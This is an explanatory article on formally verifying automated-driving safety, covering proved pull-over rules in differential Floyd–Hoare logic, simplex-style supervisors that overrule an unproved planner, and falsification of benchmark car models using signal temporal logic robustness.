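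Programs in dL may contain free choices, which suits modelling other drivers, who may act in several ways. dFHL programs are deterministic, so each starting state leads to one outcome, which the group considered easier for practitioners to use. The group chose Hoare's notation because a journey made of several manoeuvres becomes a chain in which the postcondition of each manoeuvre is the precondition of the next. The main technical novelty of dFHL is its rule for the differential while, which handles continuous motion and a safety condition together. The group designed dFHL with a translation into dL in mind and believed one was possible, but was still working on it in 2022.

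### From a scenario to a rule

The method first describes the scenario in four parts: a list of variables, a safety condition, an environmental condition and a goal. For the pull-over, the variables are the lane, position, speed and acceleration of each car. The safety condition requires the subject vehicle at all times to keep the RSS safe distance from any car ahead in its lane, stay within the speed limit and brake no harder than b_min. The environmental condition contains the assumptions about the subject vehicle's surroundings, including that the other cars hold their speeds. The goal is to be stopped at the required point in Lane 3.

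The model is deliberately coarse. It ignores a car's sideways position within its lane and treats a car that is changing lanes as occupying both lanes. This simplification suits motorways with light traffic better than city streets.

Next, a person splits the journey into stages, each with a goal of its own, and proposes responses for each stage:

| Stage | Goal | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Enough room to enter Lane 2 between the two cars there | Accelerate and brake; accelerate, cruise and brake; only accelerate; only brake |
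| 1. Prepare (alternative) | Enough room to enter Lane 2 behind both cars | Brake and cruise; only brake |
| 2. First lane change | In Lane 2 | Cruise, then brake if necessary |
| 3. Second lane change | On the shoulder | Cruise, then brake if necessary |
| 4. Stop | At rest at the required point | Cruise, then brake |

The goals of the first stage require a particular speed as well as a free space. To merge between the two cars, the subject vehicle must match the speed of the one in front, and to merge behind both it must slow to the legal minimum. These requirements are partly a matter of good driving, but they also make the later proofs much shorter, because a subject vehicle that is no faster than the car ahead and never accelerates cannot lose its safe distance while the other car holds its speed. For simplicity, the group left out the option of overtaking both cars.

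### Working backwards

The conditions come last, and the group computes them from the end of the journey to the beginning. The condition for stopping on the shoulder is the inequality above. The condition for the second lane change then has to guarantee two things: that the subject vehicle reaches the shoulder, and that the stopping condition holds when it gets there. With A₃ and A₄ as the conditions of the third and fourth stages, the group has to prove

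$$\{A_3\}\;\alpha_3\;\{\text{on the shoulder} \wedge A_4\} : \text{safety and environmental conditions}$$

and then repeat the step for the stages before it. Floyd–Hoare logic has a rule for joining the results. If α leads safely from A to B and β leads safely from B to C, then α followed by β leads safely from A to C.

The braking-distance inequality is also the main part of the condition at each earlier stage. The group allows up to three seconds for a lane change. If the subject vehicle starts the second lane change at 20 m/s with exactly 50 metres left, it has to brake throughout. After three seconds it has covered 42 metres, slowed to 8 m/s and reached the shoulder. It needs all of the remaining 8 metres to stop.

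If the subject vehicle started in Lane 1, 50 metres would not be enough. It would have to brake immediately and would stop after five seconds, but two lane changes take up to six seconds. A condition that covers the whole journey must therefore allow enough time to change lanes as well as enough distance to brake.

The first stage takes the most work because its requirements conflict. In the example with a car alongside at 20 m/s, suppose the speed limit is 28 m/s and the legal minimum is 10 m/s. To merge ahead of the neighbouring car, the subject vehicle accelerates to 28 m/s, holds that speed for about two seconds and brakes back to 20 m/s. This gains the necessary 40.4 metres but uses about 201 metres of road, and the vehicle still needs at least 50 metres to stop. The front car in Lane 2 must also have started at least 80.8 metres ahead, and the car in Lane 1 at least 127 metres ahead.

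Merging behind takes much less distance. The subject vehicle brakes to 10 m/s within 37.5 metres and is then 12.5 metres behind its neighbour. The required safe distance at that point is zero, since a car at 10 m/s can stop in less space than one at 20 m/s, even if it brakes more gently. The two lane changes and the stop take another 47.5 metres, for a total of 85. If the required point is 150 metres away, only this option works.

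The final step combines the individual conditions into one rule. The subject vehicle may rely on the rule if any of the conditions holds, and its proper response is the chain of manoeuvres for that condition. The pull-over has eleven conditions: six for the first stage, two for each lane change and one for the stop. Some apply to a car that is already partway through the pull-over, for example in Lane 2. This is useful because the rule is meant for a simple backup controller, which may have to take over from the main planner at any point.

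The rule contains dozens of inequalities when written out in full, which a computer can check easily but a person can hardly read. This weakens one argument for proofs, that anyone can follow why the car is safe. A regulator could realistically inspect only the scenario, the stages and the assumptions.

### A stop that may be occupied

To test the method on a harder case, the group added a third driving lane and a second stopping point. The subject vehicle should stop at the first point unless another vehicle is parked there, in which case it must go on to the second. It can detect the parked vehicle only within a limited range, which the group assumed to be at least 50 metres.

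The derivation has six stages instead of four. The subject vehicle stays in Lane 3, next to the shoulder, until it is close enough to see whether the first point is free. The program then branches, either to the first point or to the second, and the proof covers both cases.

The sensing distance also limits the speed. With b_min at 4 m/s², a car that learns only 50 metres ahead that the first point is free can stop there if it is travelling at 20 m/s or less. At 25 m/s it would need 78 metres. The safety rule therefore includes the sensing distance as a number that an engineer can test. But the model assumes that detection is perfect within that range. If a learned component overlooks the parked vehicle at 40 metres, the program follows the wrong branch and the theorem no longer applies.

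### What the theorem guarantees

The group's main theorem is that if the quadruple for every stage is valid, then the combined condition and response form a valid rule for the whole scenario. This means that a car that starts the response while the condition holds reaches the goal and maintains the safety condition throughout. The proof is short because it relies mostly on the joining rules, so any mistake is likely to be in an individual stage or in the description of the scenario.

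That description assumes that the other cars hold constant speeds, which real drivers don't. The group argued that violating this assumption threatens only the goal, not safety, because the subject vehicle always keeps the RSS safe distance from the cars ahead. If the front car in Lane 2 brakes suddenly, the subject vehicle still has room to stop behind it but may then miss the shoulder.

This argument is sound only if something makes the subject vehicle brake. The pull-over response is a fixed sequence of cruising, accelerating and braking, and it does not react to a car that slows down unexpectedly. The group therefore expected a second safety layer to monitor the safe distance and brake when necessary, giving up the goal. Collision avoidance then depends on the older rule and its assumptions about how hard others brake. The subject vehicle can also disturb the traffic itself. If it merges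 40.4 metres ahead of another car and brakes at 4 m/s² during the next lane change, the gap shrinks by 18 metres in three seconds, and the driver behind has to brake too to restore a safe distance.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a rule is useful. A rule whose condition is never true satisfies the definition, because no car can ever start its response. How often a rule applies depends on how many good responses people think of. The group's answer was that people can start by imitating human drivers and extend the rule later, since each new response adds another way to satisfy the condition and leaves the existing proofs intact. It also planned an automated search for responses that people had missed. None of this shows that a given rule is close to the best possible one, and for the pull-over the group relied on its own judgement that little was missing.

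### How much a computer has checked

The 2022 derivation was only partly formal. The researchers used Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics, to solve the equations of motion, keep track of the cases and check that one formula about positions and speeds implies another. But Mathematica does not support dFHL quadruples, so no computer checked the application of the proof rules. The researchers wrote those steps in ordinary language beside the formulas for human reviewers to follow.

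They argued that this gives high confidence, because most mistakes in such work are in the algebra of motion, which Mathematica handled. That is plausible for cars that cruise, accelerate or brake at constant rates, since their motion has exact solutions. It is still weaker evidence than a proof in a theorem prover, such as the one for the safe-distance rule. By 2022 the group had formalised only part of the pull-over reasoning in KeYmaera X, by hand. It called the experience encouraging and expected a complete system to take considerable time and effort.

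The other obstacle is the time needed to derive the rules. Based on one member's experience, the group estimated that an expert needs several days to derive a rule for a scenario as complex as the pull-over. Someone with a background in formal logic would need about two weeks of training first. The National Institute of Informatics gave a more cautious figure in its announcement, a few weeks per complex scenario. Hasuo expects hundreds of scenarios. At five working days each, 300 scenarios would take one person 1,500 working days, or between six and seven years. At three weeks each, they would take about twenty years.

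Either total is small compared with the effort of developing an automated car, and several people can work on different stages in parallel. The rules contain b_min, the speed limit and similar values as symbols, so changing the brakes or the country does not require a new proof. But these estimates leave out the work of identifying the scenarios and showing that together they cover what the car will meet on the road.

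In 2022 the group reported that it could fully automate the search for responses and conditions for merging behind both cars. This case is easier because driving more slowly helps with every requirement, so none of them conflict. The search still needed a person for merging between two cars. By June 2023, according to NII Today, the project was also working on automating scenario creation.

The group's later papers extended the method to new cases and continued to use dFHL. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* applied it to intersections in August 2023. In the same month, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* cited the large number of rules, accountability and maintenance as reasons for abandoning pen-and-paper derivations.

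*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) modelled the safety architecture of the software that carries out the rule, using the pull-over as its example. Event-B is a formal method in which engineers begin with an abstract model of a system and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model respects the previous one. The times for which the subject vehicle should cruise, brake or accelerate came from the existing GA-RSS derivation. An Event-B model of this kind can help to show that the software follows the rule correctly, but the rule itself still depends on that derivation.

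## Simulating a proved fallback that supervises an unproved planner

The pull-over rule is useful only if the manoeuvre starts while the rule's condition still holds. Hasuo's group used a supervisor that runs alongside the ordinary path planner, keeps checking the condition and takes over when the condition is about to be violated. This general approach, called runtime assurance, leaves the complex software unproved and adds a simpler mechanism that can overrule it during driving.

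### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture is a common design for runtime assurance. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it runs. An advanced controller does most of the driving and is designed for comfort, progress and fuel economy as well as safety. A baseline controller is simpler and designed mainly for safety. A decision module tests the current situation and uses the advanced controller whenever it can, switching to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical and back again afterwards.

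An RSS rule fits this design because the decision module can test the rule's condition and the baseline controller can carry out the proper response. The group calls the result an RSS-supervised controller.

Suppose the subject vehicle follows another car and both drive at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The group's 2022 simulations used a response time of 0.3 seconds and values of 0.98, 2.94 and 8 m/s² for a_max, b_min and b_max, which give a safe distance of 26.7 metres. If the planner lets the gap shrink from 40 metres to 30, the decision module does not intervene. Just before the gap reaches 26.7 metres, the baseline controller takes over and brakes. The planner resumes control once the gap exceeds the safe distance by a clear margin.

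### Why the planner can stay a black box

The proof uses the same induction that extended the safe-distance theorem to a whole drive, but with two controllers. The planner drives only while the condition holds, and the baseline controller starts the proper response just before the condition would fail.

This argument doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its trajectories, so it holds even if the planner is a neural network or contains a serious bug. The group has to prove only that the baseline controller is safe and that the decision module switches to it soon enough, assuming that the car brakes and steers as the model describes.

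*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* states the argument exactly. Its general theorem includes a formal statement about the advanced controller in which every starting condition, result and guarantee is "true". The statement still requires the controller's program to end, and the pull-over proof also requires that the controller not skip a lane, but neither requirement concerns how well it drives.

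The alternative is to prove the planner itself correct. Rizaldi and colleagues did this in 2018 with a theorem prover, but Hasuo's group pointed out that this method needs a complete model of the controller, which must therefore be very simple. Another approach is to compute every output a neural network can produce, but according to *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), techniques for this were then limited to plain feed-forward networks and became complicated for the convolutional networks used on images.

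That work also shows how a designer can lose the benefit of the simplex architecture. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to decide how to combine the two controllers. A learned switch may well give smoother driving, but the safety argument above depends almost entirely on the switch. If nobody can prove that it acts in time, a proof about the baseline controller establishes little about the whole car.

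Hasuo proposed leaving the advanced controller in charge in scenarios without a rule. The car is then no worse off than it would be without a supervisor, but it has no guarantee. A reader of a safety case would need to know what share of the car's driving the rules cover.

### The 2022 experiment

The group tested the pull-over rule in this role when it published the method in 2022. The advanced controller was a research prototype from Mazda, unrelated to the company's products. At each time step, the prototype generates many short candidate paths, scores them for safety, progress, feasibility, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and chooses the one with the best weighted total.

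The researchers simulated three versions of the subject vehicle. The first used the planner alone. In the second, a supervisor enforced the older collision-avoiding rules by braking whenever a car ahead was too close and aborting a lane change unless there was a safe distance both in front and behind. In the third, the supervisor instead used the goal-aware rule for the whole pull-over.

Each car started at 10 or 14 m/s, and the stopping point was 140, 160 or 180 metres ahead. The group also varied the starting positions of the three other cars in steps of five metres. The listed values give 4,500 combinations after excluding those in which the rear car in Lane 2 would start faster than the car in front of it. The group discarded every situation in which no condition of the goal-aware rule held during the first half second, which left 2,350, or 52 per cent.

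| | Planner alone | With collision-avoiding rules | With goal-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reached the stopping point | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Mean travel time | 14.97 s | 16.23 s | 14.47 s |
| Longest travel time | 27.8 s | 26.6 s | 20.7 s |
| Mean accumulated jerk | 0.45 m/s² | 0.36 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |
| Mean share of journey under the baseline controller | none | 9.8% | 34.6% |

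Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. The group counted only jerk above a comfort threshold of 0.5 m/s³.

The planner alone had no collisions, so the experiment can't show that supervision prevents them. The scenario assumes that the other cars hold their speeds, so even a dangerously short gap does no harm. The evidence for safety is that both supervisors reduced violations of RSS safe distances to zero or nearly zero. The planner alone broke a safe distance in 12.8 per cent of the situations, for up to 0.8 seconds at a time, and in the worst case it left only about 18 per cent of the required distance. At 14 m/s, that would be a gap of less than five metres instead of the required 26.7.

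In the group's example run, all four cars travel at 14 m/s and the stopping point is 140 metres ahead. The rear car in Lane 2 starts five metres behind the subject vehicle. With the planner alone, the subject vehicle cuts in front of that car and stops after 9.8 seconds, violating the safe distance by 82 per cent. Under the collision-avoiding rules, the supervisor repeatedly blocks the planner's attempts to cut in until the subject vehicle has passed the stopping point. Under the goal-aware rule, the subject vehicle brakes, merges behind the other car and stops at the stopping point after 14 seconds.

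Supervision did not always make the car more cautious. In another run, the subject vehicle travelled at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s, with the rear car in Lane 2 starting 10 metres ahead of the subject vehicle. The planner alone merged behind that car and took 15.9 seconds, or 23.3 seconds with the collision-avoiding rules. The goal-aware controller accelerated, merged in front and finished in 11.8 seconds while keeping every safe distance. Runs like this explain the goal-aware controller's shorter average time, and its harsh acceleration helps explain its higher jerk.

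The set-up favours the goal-aware rule because the group discarded situations where the rule didn't apply. The theorem already predicts success in the remaining situations, so the 100 per cent result mostly confirms that the implementation works. The group expected that no controller could have stopped safely at the required point in the discarded situations, but left checking this to future work. The collision-avoiding rules might have compared better on the full set, where the goal-aware rule would sometimes have provided no manoeuvre.

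The other choice was to use what the group called a "surrogate" for the baseline controller. The researchers reused Mazda's planner and changed its scoring function to favour the candidate path closest to the proper response, rather than programming the proper responses directly. The simulated fallback therefore only approximated the proved one, and the group attributed the rare violations under the goal-aware rule to this. The largest was 5.16 per cent of the required distance, or 1.4 metres when that distance is 26.7 metres. This is small, but a safety case could not cite the theorem for this controller without a further argument that the approximation is good enough.

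Checking one of the more complicated conditions took about 20 microseconds on an ordinary quad-core processor, so checking even a thousand of them one after another would take about 20 milliseconds.

### What a learned planner would add

Mazda's prototype planner used sampling and optimisation, not learning, so the experiment is evidence about supervising a conventional planner that already drove without collisions. The safety argument would apply unchanged to a learned planner, but several practical questions would remain open.

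Even with a competent planner, the fallback drove for more than a third of the average journey. The group found this acceptable because pulling over is urgent. If a planner needed as much correction on an ordinary trip, the proved rules would drive much of the way and make the ride harsher.

Another question is what happens when the supervisor hands control back. The learned planner may have to take over in a situation that was rare in its training data, such as halfway through a braking manoeuvre that the fallback began. The theorem still rules out a collision, but the planner could trigger one intervention after another and make no progress.

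The decision module also needs the positions and speeds of nearby cars. A network trained to go straight from camera images to a trajectory may not output them, so the car would need separate perception software for the supervisor. The theorem does not cover errors in that software.

### A second layer that gives up the goal

In 2022 the group expected the goal-aware rule to need a second safety layer for traffic in which other cars change speed. In 2023 it proposed a layered simplex architecture that adds this layer by using the collision-avoiding rule as a fallback for the goal-aware rule.

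| Controller in charge | What it relies on | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller (the planner) | A rule's condition holds with a margin | No more than the layers below can secure |
| Goal-aware baseline controller | Other cars hold their speeds | No collision, and a stop at the required point |
| Collision-avoiding baseline controller | Cars behind keep their own safe distance | No collision, but perhaps no stop at the required point |

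If the car in front of the intended gap brakes, the collision-avoiding controller takes over. Once that car returns to a steady speed, the goal-aware controller can try again, possibly with a different manoeuvre. The subject vehicle loses guarantees step by step as conditions around it worsen, which engineers call graceful degradation.

The assumption about cars behind is new, and it matters because the subject vehicle may have to brake in a driving lane, where no braking rule can protect it from a driver who follows too closely. The group excluded such collisions on the RSS principle that the car behind is responsible for them. That is reasonable for liability, but passengers stopped on a motorway could still be hit from behind.

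The group simulated the layered design with the same Mazda prototype, varying the starting positions and speeds, the stopping point, and whether and when other cars braked. No run ended in a collision, and the subject vehicle reached the shoulder whenever the other cars held their speeds. The group described these results only in words, without giving the number of runs or a comparison with an unsupervised planner, so they are weaker evidence than the 2022 experiment.

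Two runs show the layers working together. The subject vehicle starts at 14 m/s and the other cars at 10 m/s, and the goal-aware controller begins accelerating the vehicle to merge between the two cars in Lane 2. The front car then brakes at 3 m/s². If it brakes for half a second, the subject vehicle switches to collision avoidance, waits, and then completes the original merge. If it brakes for two seconds, the gap is no longer usable, and the subject vehicle merges behind both cars instead. The subject vehicle reaches its stop in both runs, although the theorem no longer guarantees this.

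### Proving things about interrupted programs

The 2022 logic, dFHL, has no convenient way to describe a manoeuvre that is interrupted partway. The 2023 extension adds the program "α as long as C", which runs α and stops it as soon as the condition C fails. A fallback is then this program followed by a second program, β, which runs if α was cut short. The group defined another construct for a simplex architecture, which can also switch back.

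The extension also splits the safety condition in two. In a dFHL quadruple, "other cars hold their speeds" and "no collision occurs" belong to the same condition, although one is an assumption about the world and the other is a promise. The new logic writes a quintuple:

$$A : [P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : G$$

If α starts in a state where P holds, and the assumption A holds throughout, then α ends in a state where Q holds, and the guarantee G holds throughout.

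The group proved two main rules for fallbacks. One applies when the stronger assumption is true. If α by itself keeps C true, β never starts, and the fallback program guarantees everything that α does. In the pull-over, adding the collision-avoiding layer therefore doesn't affect the goal-aware manoeuvre when the other cars drive steadily.

The other rule covers interruption, and the proof must show that β can start safely whenever α stops. For the pull-over, C requires a safe distance ahead, a safe distance in the next lane if a lane change is about to begin, and zero acceleration for every other car. If the car ahead starts to brake, its acceleration jumps at once, but its position and speed change only gradually. The distance is therefore still at least the safe distance at the moment of the switch, and the collision-avoiding response can begin. In the model, the subject vehicle's lane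 changes instantly, so C checks the next lane beforehand.

The researchers proved this last step by reasoning directly about the possible motions, outside the rules of the logic. The rest follows from proofs about the two controllers, so a team could replace one controller without redoing all the proofs.

If the planner can regain control, the system might alternate between controllers forever, much as the planner kept trying to cut in during the 2022 experiment. In the group's design, the planner loses control at one margin above the safe distance and regains it only above a larger one. Because this alone doesn't prove that the switching ends, the group also described a counter that keeps the baseline controller in charge after a set number of switches, and a timer that sets a minimum period for each intervention and a final time after which the planner can't regain control.

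The published theorems for the full three-controller system don't include such a device. They prove that the car is at the required point if the program ends ("partial correctness"), but not that the program ends. A car that switched back and forth while cruising in Lane 1 would satisfy them. dFHL had closed this loophole for the pull-over manoeuvre alone. The guarantee against collisions is unaffected because it applies at every moment.

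The weaker pull-over theorem, as printed, also has a smaller flaw. It still assumes that every other car drives at or above the legal minimum speed, so it doesn't cover a car that brakes to a standstill. This looks like an oversight, because the underlying distance rule covers a front car that stops, and a one-lane example in the same work assumes only that the front car doesn't reverse. A safety case has to quote theorems as they stand, so someone would have to correct this one first.

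### Computing safe sets while driving

An RSS-supervised car checks conditions that people derived in advance. In 2018, Pek and Althoff proposed computing the guarantee during the drive instead, using reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach. Their method works with the set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) shows how software can use a related check. Each part of the software that proposes a behaviour must deliver both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier then computes all the places other road users could occupy under the worst behaviour the model allows, and checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids them. This allows the planned trajectory to be based on more optimistic assumptions.

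These worst-case regions grow quickly. A car at 14 m/s that may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 4 m/s² can be anywhere in a stretch of 6 metres after one second, and of almost 24 metres after two. Online checking therefore works best over short periods and has to be repeated as the car moves.

Hasuo's group thought the two methods suit different roads. Online checking uses the actual situation, so it probably produces less cautious driving and suits city streets, where the layout varies and decisions are short-term. RSS rules suit motorways, where manoeuvres such as pulling over need longer plans. A rule written in symbols before the drive can also serve as a standard for liability or regulation, unlike a numerical result computed in one car at one moment. The group made this comparison without running the two methods against each other.

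### When the switch comes too late

In the proofs, the decision module acts at the exact moment a condition fails. A real module checks at intervals, and the brakes need time to respond, so the response time ρ in the safe-distance formula has to cover the checking, computing and braking delays. In the example at 14 m/s, ρ is 0.3 seconds and the safe distance is 26.7 metres. If the delays add up to 0.5 seconds, the car needs 30.6 metres, and in the worst case the switch comes 3.9 metres too late.

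The margins have the same weakness, because the model has no delay and the layered theorems therefore hold for any positive margin, however small. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the planner accelerates at 0.98 m/s², the spare distance initially shrinks by about 19 metres per second. A decision module that checks ten times a second would need a margin of nearly two metres to preserve the full safe distance.

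Small mistakes in the test itself can have the same effect. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) modelled several versions of a decision module for driving within a lane, differing only in their decision logic, and proved them correct with KeYmaera X. The proof attempts exposed dangerous edge cases that subtle changes had introduced. An engineer who tunes the switch for a smoother ride could create such a case without noticing, so each change to the decision module needs a new proof, even though changes to the planner do not.

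### When there is no fallback

The argument assumes that a rule's condition holds when supervision begins, but other drivers can suddenly make it false. Suppose a car cuts in ten metres ahead of the subject vehicle, with both at 14 m/s, and then brakes at 8 m/s². The proper response, braking at 2.94 m/s², needs a gap of 26.7 metres, so the cars collide. Braking at 8 m/s² would need a gap of only 4.8 metres and avoid the collision. The proved fallback is therefore not always the best available action, and a car needs an emergency braking system for when no rule's condition holds.

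On ice, the fallback fails for a different reason. If the road allows only 1 m/s² of braking, stopping from 14 m/s takes 98 metres instead of 33, and the decision module will switch far too late unless it receives information about the surface. A layered design doesn't help much here, because both fallbacks use the same brakes.

A shared fault could also disable the planner and its fallback together. In the 2022 simulation, the fallback was the planner with a different scoring function, so a bug in the code that generates candidate paths would have affected both. A production car would need a separately written fallback, preferably on its own computer and power supply. The proof can't establish that the planner and the fallback are independent.

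## Searching benchmark models for failures

Proving a simple fallback correct does not verify the rest of the car's software, or the engine, gearbox and brake controllers that the fallback depends on. For systems too complex to prove correct, the project turned to falsification, a search for failures that needs only a simulator and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL). In 2019 Hasuo listed search-based testing, the wider family that includes falsification, among the methods that companies could use off the shelf. The experiments below use published benchmark models, mostly of car components, so they measure how well the search algorithms work, not how safe any car is.

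### From a specification to a search

Falsification repeats these steps:

1. An engineer writes the requirement in STL, for example that the speed stays below 120 for the first 30 seconds.
2. The search program proposes an input, such as a throttle signal and a brake signal for those 30 seconds.
3. A simulator computes how the system responds.
4. A monitor calculates the robustness of the response, which is a number for how far it is from violating the specification.
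5. If the robustness is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, an optimiser uses the results so far to choose the next input.

The search also ends when it runs out of time or simulations.

Fainekos and Pappas proposed this use of robustness in 2009. A monitor that only returns "satisfied" or "violated" gives the same answer for a run that peaks at a speed of 70 as for one that peaks at 119. Their robustness values are 50 and 1, so the optimiser can continue from the faster run. The definitions follow the structure of the formula:

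| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| always A | The smallest value of A over the time interval |

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". As an example, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use a specification that the speed must be above 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Its robustness over 30 seconds is

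$$\min_{0\le t\le 30}\ \max\bigl(4000-\mathrm{rpm}(t),\ \mathrm{speed}(t)-20\bigr)$$

Suppose a run has only three moments:

| Moment | rpm | Speed | 4000 − rpm | Speed − 20 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 15 | 1,000 | −5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,300 | 60 | −300 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 25 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

The smallest value in the last column is 40, so the run satisfies the specification with a margin of 40. If the speed at moment 2 were 12 instead of 60, both margins at that moment would be negative and the robustness would be −8, so the run would violate the specification.

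These signals come from the automatic transmission model, a standard benchmark. It takes a throttle value from 0 to 100 and a brake value from 0 to 325, and computes the vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. Searches usually divide the time into a few intervals and hold each input constant within each interval. With two inputs and five intervals, the optimiser has ten numbers to choose.

### Where hill climbing gets stuck

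Most of the project's comparisons used Breach, an established falsification tool, as the baseline. Breach offers several general-purpose optimisers. The strongest is usually CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that keeps a population of candidate inputs and samples new ones around the best. These optimisers search for inputs with lower robustness, and they can get stuck in a local minimum, an input that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

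One benchmark specification requires that the speed stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 during the last second. To violate it, a car has to exceed 100 and then brake hard. Among runs in which the car reaches a steady speed and holds it, the lowest robustness is 17.5, at a speed of 82.5. Driving faster throughout raises the margin above 65, and driving slower throughout raises the margin below 100. To lower the robustness further, the search has to raise the speed early in the run and reduce it at the end.

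Robustness can also give the optimiser no guidance. If a specification applies only in fourth gear, its robustness is infinite until a run reaches fourth gear, so the optimiser can get there only by chance.

### Tree search above, hill climbing below

The project's first remedy was to control where the hill climbing takes place. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) divides the run into five stretches of time and, for the transmission model, the possible inputs into 15 regions, such as low throttle with hard braking. Choosing one region for each stretch gives 759,375 possible sequences. The upper layer of the algorithm explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from computer Go.

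Each time the algorithm adds a node, the lower layer runs an ordinary optimiser for a few seconds. This optimiser must stay inside the regions chosen so far but may use any input for the remaining stretches. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the value of the node, and every node above takes the lowest value among its children. To decide where to go next, the algorithm gives each child a score:

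$$\left(1-\frac{R}{R_{\max}}\right)+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

R is the child's robustness, R_max the largest in the tree, N the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. The left-hand term is larger for regions that have already given low robustness, and the square root is larger for regions with few visits. If R_max = 40, N = 20 and c = 0.2, a child with a robustness of 10 after five visits scores 0.97, and a child with a robustness of 20 after one visit scores 0.99. The algorithm therefore tries the second child next, although its result so far is worse.

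Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the transmission model, a fuel controller that must keep the air-to-fuel ratio close to a target, and a floating robot with four boosters. The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten. Both Breach and the tree search used CMA-ES as the optimiser.

| Specification | Random inputs | Breach | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
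| Speed is at least 20 in third gear | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed below 100 for 29 s, or above 65 at the end | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| No sudden drop from very high to very low rpm | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Air-fuel ratio stays within 5% of target | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| No deviation above 1% that lasts 4 s | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Robot cannot reach its destination | 4 | 10 | 10 |

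In total, the tree search succeeded in 73 of 80 searches, Breach in 56 and random sampling in 41. The tree search's advantage is clearest on the two specifications for which random sampling never found a violation. It was slower than Breach on some specifications. On the "below 100 or above 65" specification, its successful searches took 787 seconds on average, against 209 for Breach. Both methods had a time limit of about 900 seconds.

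Two details weaken the comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose tree search settings that worked well across these same specifications, and they noted that performance depended heavily on the settings. A more elaborate search is also not always better, since random sampling beat both methods on the 1% deviation.

### When one quantity hides another

The definitions of "and" and "or" cause a different difficulty, called the scale problem. Suppose a specification requires the speed to stay below 120 and the engine to stay below 4,780 rpm. A run that peaks at a speed of 100 and an engine speed of 4,500 rpm has margins of 20 and 280, and its robustness is the smaller margin, 20. If the next input raises the peak engine speed to 4,740 rpm, the engine margin shrinks to 40 but the robustness is still 20, so the optimiser gets no signal that the run came closer to the engine limit.

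With "or", the robustness is the larger of the two values, so the engine speed hides the road speed. In the earlier example, a run in which the engine never exceeds 3,000 rpm has a robustness of at least 1,000, whatever the car's speed. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour turns a margin of 1,000 into 60,000 and makes the problem worse. Many industrial specifications are exposed to this problem because they have the form "if this event occurs, then that countermeasure follows", which is equivalent to "either this event does not occur or that countermeasure follows".

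Researchers had tried replacing the minimum and maximum with other operations, such as sums and products, but these depend on scale too. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini avoided combining the numbers by having their algorithm pick one half of the specification in each round and try to violate that half alone. They treated this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between testing slot machines with unknown payouts and using the best one so far.

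The reward for each half is its "hill-climbing gain":

$$\frac{\text{largest robustness so far}-\text{latest robustness}}{\text{largest robustness so far}}$$

If the search has reduced the speed margin from 50 to 40, the gain is 0.2. If it has reduced the engine margin from 1,000 to 400 revolutions per minute, the gain is 0.6, and the algorithm will usually work on the engine. The gain would still be 0.6 in revolutions per hour, where the margin falls from 60,000 to 24,000, because the unit cancels out. The algorithm sometimes tries the less promising half, either with a small fixed probability or by adding the same kind of bonus for rarely tried options as in the tree search.

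A requirement joined by "and" is violated when either half fails, but one joined by "or" is violated only when both halves fail at the same moment. So when the algorithm works on one half of an "or", it counts only the moments at which the other half already fails. In the example requiring a speed above 20, it looks for a low speed only when the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. This gives no guidance if such moments never occur, so the method assumes that each half is fairly easy to violate on its own.

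The experiments used the transmission model, the fuel controller and a system with a neural-network controller. To test the effect of units, the researchers multiplied the speed by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and the air-fuel deviation by factors up to 1,000. They reported that changing the units barely affected their method, and that it also outperformed Breach on the original benchmarks, which suffer little from the scale problem. Breach also used CMA-ES, so the gain should come from how the method handles "and" and "or" rather than from a better optimiser. The published algorithms cover only specifications of the form "always (A and B)" or "always (A or B)".

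### Trying simple inputs first

Both methods still rely on hill climbing. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a random search that starts with the simplest inputs. ERATO funded this work, as it did the bandit paper. The tool, FalStar, arranges the possible inputs in levels of increasing detail. With a throttle and a brake, level 0 contains the four combinations of their minimum and maximum values. Level 1 sets either the throttle or the brake to its midpoint, level 2 adds quarter points, and so on. Coarse levels can also use longer stretches of time.

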